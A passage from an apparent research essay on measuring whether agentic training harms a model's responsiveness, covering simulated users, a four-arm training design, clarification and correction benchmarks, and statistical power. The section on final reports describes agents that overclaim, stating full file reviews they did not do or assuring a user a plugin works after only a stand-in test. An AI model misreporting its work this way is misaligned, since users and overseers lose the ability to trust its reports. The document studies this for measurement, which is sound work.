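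Rewarding questions directly has the same weakness as counting them, because a model can ask more questions without being any more attentive to the person. In one experiment, Bao and colleagues gave the agent a bonus whenever it asked for missing information or otherwise tried to repair a gap. More than a third of the bonuses went to routine questions after the opening message, and success on new tasks didn't improve.

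### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

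The simulated users were too easy to work with. They were more polite than people, gave more information at once, and pushed back less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's. An agent that trains with such users gets little practice at drawing out information or dealing with an irritated customer.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of communication, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match people. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models that developers had fine-tuned to behave more like users or people scored lower than most of the general models. In a small test, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

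The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's apparent skill. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 18 tasks where the agent had succeeded half the time, on average, with a simulated user, it succeeded 45.2% of the time with human participants in the United States.

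The averages were close, but the differences were larger within groups of tasks. Tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, while tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of the second difference may be due to chance, because a task can fail five times in a row without being impossible.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the first group. A developer who trained or tested only with simulated users could miss that difference.

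Rewards can be unrealistic too. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, when the automatic check marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time. When the check marked a success, 33% of people said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. People can also misjudge, since a customer might not notice that a refund went to the wrong card. But an agent trained only on the check learns to meet a standard quite different from the customer's judgement.

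The image study provides the best evidence that training with simulated users can still help real people. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people write requests for images that matched a photograph, then answer the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90, and the final descriptions and images matched the photographs better. The conversations had more words (267 compared with 195), but the rounds took less time (440 seconds compared with 534).

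So a simulated user doesn't need to be very realistic to teach a model to ask better questions. But both assistants in the study asked a question at every turn until the person stopped them, so the study tested what they asked, not whether they asked at the right times. The studies of ToolWOZ, software repair and proactive questioning measured success only with simulated users. No one has yet tested whether agents trained this way would ask a real bookkeeper about the date format and then get on with the work.

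## How to measure the trade-off

No study so far has trained two versions of a model on the same conversation data, one with agentic training and one without, and then compared how well they ask questions, take corrections and report on their work. A laboratory could run that experiment on a small model. Testing responsiveness would be harder than training the two versions, because responsiveness has several parts and no single test covers them all.

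### One checkpoint, four arms

The developer should train four versions of the model from the same checkpoint: "neither", "chat only", "agent only" and "both". That checkpoint should already be able to use both the chat format and the tool-call format. Otherwise, a version without agentic training could fail in a coding tool merely because it can't write a valid call. The developer should train the "chat only" and "both" versions on the same conversation examples, the same number of times.

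The "both" arm takes more training steps than "chat only", so a fifth arm should control for the extra steps. It could train on the conversation data and spend the same number of extra steps on maths problems without tools. Cai and colleagues found that maths training lowers chat scores, so a drop in chat scores in the "both" arm might come from any training on checkable answers. If scores drop just as much in the maths arm, tool use is probably not the cause.

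Their study is also the closest existing design, with chat-only, maths-only and mixed runs. Replacing the maths with agentic tasks would provide most of the runs needed, but the tests would also have to change because their chat benchmarks only grade replies.

Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three seeds per arm, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be about 4.6 points at best, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about seven seeds per arm. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation, because it only makes the scores of the same few models more precise. Reflection AI notes that the confidence intervals it used to compare versions of Beam leave out variation between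 training runs.

Every arm should be tested in both a chat interface and an agent interface, since the same weights can behave differently in each. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on tasks with complete and incomplete instructions. When instructions were incomplete, the average rate of asking questions varied about twice as much between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) as between models (3.9). Most of the spread between harnesses came from one, NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

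For interface $k$, let $S_k$ be an arm's average responsiveness score over its seeds. The transfer effect is

$$\tau_k = S_k(\text{both}) - S_k(\text{chat only}).$$

A negative value is negative transfer. The scores below are invented.

| Arm | Responsiveness in chat | Responsiveness in agent interface | Agentic tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 30 | 12% |
| Chat only | 71 | 58 | 15% |
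| Agent only | 38 | 33 | 52% |
| Both | 70 | 49 | 51% |

The transfer effect is −1 in chat and −9 in the agent interface, so testing only in chat would have missed nearly all of the harm. The last column matters because a transfer effect near zero means little if the agentic training didn't work. Here, responsiveness in the agent interface falls by 9 points, while the share of tasks solved rises by 36 percentage points.

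"Agent only" minus "neither" measures how agentic training changes the conversational skill that the checkpoint already had. A single interaction score that combines all four arms can turn negative near a ceiling even without interference, as the log-odds version did for search agents.

### Why two releases can give the wrong sign

As explained at the start, a new release can look better than the last one even if agentic training harmed it. With the four arms, researchers can separate that harm from the other changes. If last year's model had no agentic training and scored 45 in the agent interface, and this year's release is the "both" arm, the gain of 4 points splits as follows:

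$$\underbrace{49 - 45}_{\text{between releases}} = \underbrace{(58 - 45)}_{\text{everything else}} + \underbrace{(49 - 58)}_{\text{transfer effect}} = 13 - 9.$$

Comparing the release with last year's model can also make agentic training look harmful when it helped. If the new conversation data were poor, "chat only" might score 40 and "both" 43. The release would then score 2 points below last year's model, even though agentic training had added 3. Separating the effect of agentic training from that of the new conversation data requires the "chat only" arm.

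### Questions on complete and incomplete requests

A test of asking needs each request in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary detail removed. Let $r$ be the share of incomplete requests on which the model asks, and $f$ the share of complete ones. The first is recall. Precision is the share of the model's questions that fall on incomplete requests, so it also depends on how common those are. If they make up a share $q$ of all requests,

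$$\text{precision} = \frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)f}.$$

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, VagueBench, built from 250 requests to a commercial assistant. The table uses equal numbers of the complete versions and the vaguest ones. Its last column averages the share of vague requests on which the model asked for clarification and the share of complete ones on which it didn't. A model that always asks or never asks scores 50%.

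| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when complete | Asks when vague | Precision | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 56% | 50% |
| Prompted to ask | 42.8% | 47.2% | 52% | 52% |
| Trained by imitation | 6.4% | 85.6% | 93% | 90% |
| Trained with RL | 5.2% | 91.2% | 95% | 93% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the prompted model's results that it already had the ability to ask. But it asked about complete requests almost as often as incomplete ones, which suggests that the prompt made it more willing to ask without making it much better at telling when to. This weakens the earlier evidence that a prompt can restore questions a model has stopped asking, because ClarEval, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, includes only ambiguous requests and so can't measure needless questions.

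The trained models' scores probably overstate their ability, since their training requests came from the same pipeline as the test requests. On ambiguous questions from another dataset, the RL-trained model asked for clarification only 16.3% of the time. Precision also falls when incomplete requests are rare. If a tenth of requests were incomplete, the same model's precision would drop from 95% to 66%.

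VagueBench also has a floor problem. None of the seven standard models tested asked clarifying questions on more than 11% of vague requests. If the "chat only" model asks on 2%, agentic training can barely lower the rate, so the experiment's conversation data has to teach the model to ask first.

*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) identifies 223 matched pairs of test cases in BFCL, the tool-use test in several of the studies above. In the first case of each pair, the model has the information and tool it needs to make a change, such as placing an order, and should do so. In the second, the information or the tool is missing, and the model should hold back. gpt-5.4 acted in 83.4% of the first cases and held back in 78.0% of the second, the best average of seven models. BFCL's official score ranked it sixth on the same items because the official scorer skips the turn with the missing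 information.

Telling gpt-5.4 not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in the quality of its decisions. So when agentic training raises a model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, some of the gain could come from a greater readiness to act. The pairs can't measure whether a question was good, because a refusal also counts as holding back.

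A conflict like the one over the bookkeeper's dates appears only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each coding or database task and scored every question:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{all gaps}}.$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant, so asking many irrelevant questions lowers the score. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with fifty questions, four of them relevant, scores only 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but 11% when it had only the written request. A test of the opening message alone would miss most of these clarifying questions.

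In HiL-Bench, a simulated person answers only questions about gaps that the designers registered, so a sensible question they didn't foresee counts as irrelevant. Newer models still ask many poor questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 24% of 609 questions concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already said.

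An agent that states its assumption and carries on gets no credit under any of these scores. Telling the bookkeeper "I assumed day-first dates" is less useful than asking beforehand but far better than saying nothing, so graders should record it separately.

### Corrections in the middle of a task

If the bookkeeper tells the agent to leave the dates alone, a tester can check whether the agent does so in its next edit and in the finished files. A simple measure is the share of corrections the agent still follows at the end. For a fair comparison, each model should receive the same half-finished session and the same correction, because a model that codes better would otherwise make different mistakes and receive different corrections.

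Existing benchmarks mostly don't measure this trade-off. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded coding sessions into tasks with a simulated user who steps in when the agent goes wrong. Its steering score counts each explicit correction as 1 and each gentle nudge as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 needed the least steering, at 1.38 per task, and MiniMax-2.7 the most, at 2.17. Across seven models, the score correlated at −0.92 with success, so it largely tracks coding skill. An agent that made fewer mistakes could score better even if it ignored a larger share of the corrections it received. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent mid-turn.

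InterruptBench, from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), sends messages to the agent during long web tasks. Interruptions that force a change of plan seem harder for agents to handle than concrete corrections. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 both did better with the corrections. Both did worst on tasks where they had to ask for missing information.

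*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) offers a way to measure coding skill separately from the ability to work with a user. It runs the same tasks under two conditions, one with complete instructions at the start and one with a user who reveals them gradually, and checks the results the same way. If agentic training raised the score with complete instructions but not the score with a user, the model would have become better at coding without getting better results when working with someone.

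The corrections used in the test should resemble real ones, which sometimes follow an agent's failure to carry out a simple request. One user recorded by Baumann and colleagues asked an agent to update a README file, and it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

### The final report and the log

A grader can check an agent's report against the log of its actions without guessing at the agent's intentions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By that lenient standard, 67.9% of 1,140 runs were incomplete. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

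The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. GPT-5.6-sol gave a misleading account in 56 of 100 runs and GPT-5.6-terra in 74, but among incomplete reviews alone, sol's rate was higher, at 95% compared with 90%. Sol's overall rate was lower because it finished more reviews and so had fewer gaps to disclose. Agentic training might well have the same effect, with models finishing more tasks but disclosing a smaller share of their gaps, so researchers should report the rate for all runs and the rate for incomplete ones.

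An agent's claim to have reviewed a file is easy to check, because the log shows whether the agent opened it. Claims about results are harder to check. In one session described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real client and then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. The agent had run a test that passed, so a grader who only looked for the test in the log would have accepted the report.

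A report shouldn't repeat the log, either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that reports from 5,115 sessions mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions, which is reasonable when a typical session has 59 actions. A better test is to list in advance the few facts the user needs, such as that a specification was missing or a file wasn't checked, and then measure how many of them the report mentions and what share of its claims the log supports.

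### Whether the agent answered

Suppose the bookkeeper asks why the export broke. A tester can plant a known cause, check whether the reply names it, and check the log for file edits, since the bookkeeper asked only for an explanation. None of the benchmarks above gives a separate score for answering such questions, and tests of the finished code can't measure it. When Wu and colleagues graded reference solutions from the original sessions, about 35% of the unmet goals were things that code can't contain, such as explaining a change or answering a follow-up question.

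### Beam's human ratings

Preference ratings can cover qualities that are hard to check automatically. Every two weeks during Beam's development, Reflection AI had annotators compare replies from the latest checkpoints with those of other models on 200 to 300 prompts. They chose the better reply and rated both on nine attributes: safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Five people judged each pair, and the final label was the average of the three judgments that agreed most.

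One underlying quality factor accounted for most of the variation in the attribute ratings. Its correlation with overall preference was 0.95, so it explains about 90% of the variation in preference. The factor is convenient for ranking models, but less useful for finding out which skill agentic training has harmed. Annotators who like a reply may rate it highly on everything, which would make the separate ratings of little use for this purpose.

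The importance of the attributes also changed: coverage mattered most when the checkpoints were weak, and focus gained importance as they improved, presumably because replies by then rambled more often than they left something out. A judge tuned on early replies would have kept rewarding coverage, so Reflection AI regularly retuned its automatic judge to new human labels. In the four-arm experiment, the judge should be tuned on replies from all the arms, since one that fits "chat only" replies better could favour that arm.

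The judge compared Beam with six other models on 455 open-ended prompts and turned the results into Elo ratings. With GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000, Beam scored about 1,044. An Elo lead of $D$ corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

which is about 56% for a lead of 44. Reflection AI gives the predicted win rate as 56.5%, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge was well calibrated for this pair of models, but the match is closer than anyone could count on. If the human comparison used 250 prompts, its margin of error would be about 6 points either way.

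Length needs separate treatment, because judges tend to prefer longer replies. Reflection AI subtracted a length penalty during training for this reason. In a test, researchers can estimate the effect of length from the comparisons themselves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + \gamma d,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers "both" to "chat only", and $d$ is how much longer its reply is. The value of $\beta$ then gives the preference at equal length. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 per hundred words and "both" writes 60 words less, its win rate falls from 50% to 47% even if the replies are otherwise equally good. Researchers should also report the uncorrected figure. If agentic training makes a model so terse that it leaves out obstacles, correcting for length could hide part of the harm.

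Preference tests on single replies, like votes in a chat ranking, miss most of what makes a model responsive in agentic work. The judge can't see whether the user's answer to a question would have changed the result, so a confident repair may look better than "Which program reads this file?", even when asking would have saved the bookkeeper's export.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose agentic training lowers the win rate of "both" against "chat only" from 50% to 47%. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real fall 80% of the time needs about

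$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

independent comparisons, where $\delta$ is the size of the fall and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two sides are evenly matched.

| Fall in win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,620 |
| 2 points | 4,910 |
| 3 points | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 785 |
| 6.6 points | about 455 |
| 10 points | 196 |

With 455 prompts, as many as in Reflection AI's automatic test, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of about 6.6 points or more. Smaller shifts can still reach significance, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, but researchers will miss them more often. A real fall of 3 points would reach significance about one time in four. When it did, the measured fall would be at least 4.6 points, so the published estimate would be too large.

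For yes-or-no measures, such as whether the agent asked, both arms should get the same requests. Only requests on which they differ carry information, and the smallest reliably detectable difference is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{diff}}}{n}},$$

where $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the share of requests on which they differ. With 1,000 requests, that is 2.8 points if the arms differ on 10% of them and 4.9 if they differ on 30%.

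Repeated attempts at one task are not independent. With $m$ attempts per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times larger than if they were independent. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which used 36 tasks with 13 attempts each, this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. The 468 results per model were therefore equivalent to between 38 and 195 independent ones. Similarly, if five people judge each pair of replies about the export and their votes correlate at 0.5, detecting the 3-point fall takes about 6,540 votes on 1,308 different prompts.

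Comparing five measures in two interfaces takes ten tests. Even if agentic training had no effect, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Researchers can name one main measure in advance or apply a correction such as Holm's, which the software library described in *evalci* (2026) includes.

To show that agentic training is harmless, a study needs a confidence interval that excludes any fall large enough to matter. A non-significant result isn't enough. Intervals from −1 to +2 points and from −6 to +5 points both include zero, so neither result is significant, but only the first rules out a 3-point fall.

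### Unreliable graders and unsuitable tests

A model judge can bias the comparison even with enough data. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in the same conversation shift judges' verdicts by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, so each verdict needs a new conversation. Judges can also favour whichever reply comes first. During Beam's training, Reflection AI fixed the order for each prompt, which cancels the bias when GRPO compares attempts at that prompt. The bias wouldn't cancel when comparing two arms, so the judge should see every pair in both orders.

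Random mistakes make real differences look smaller. If a judge recognises 90% of good replies and 80% of bad ones, a true difference of 10 points appears as

$$(0.9 + 0.8 - 1) \times 10 = 7 \text{ points}.$$

That roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed. Mistakes that depend on the arm are worse, because they can make the arms look different when they aren't. For instance, a judge might mistake the confident tone of an agent's report for accuracy, so people should check a sample of verdicts from each arm separately.

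Simulated users raise the same problem when they also rate the conversation. In SWE-Together, human annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. But a simulated user that writes like a programmer may not rate conversations as a programmer would. Simulated users can also give wrong answers, which would make an agent look worse for having asked a question. In PersonaCUABench, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. If the agentic training included a simulated user, the test needs a different one, because "both" may have learned the first one's habits.

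Finally, models improve quickly, so a test can become too easy. If "chat only" already succeeds on 98% of the items, the test can't show that agentic training helped, and it may not reveal harm either. Researchers can pick items of medium difficulty, but they should use a separate training run to choose them. Otherwise, the test will include some items only because "chat only" happened to do well on them, and "both" will seem to have lost a skill that "chat only" never reliably had.
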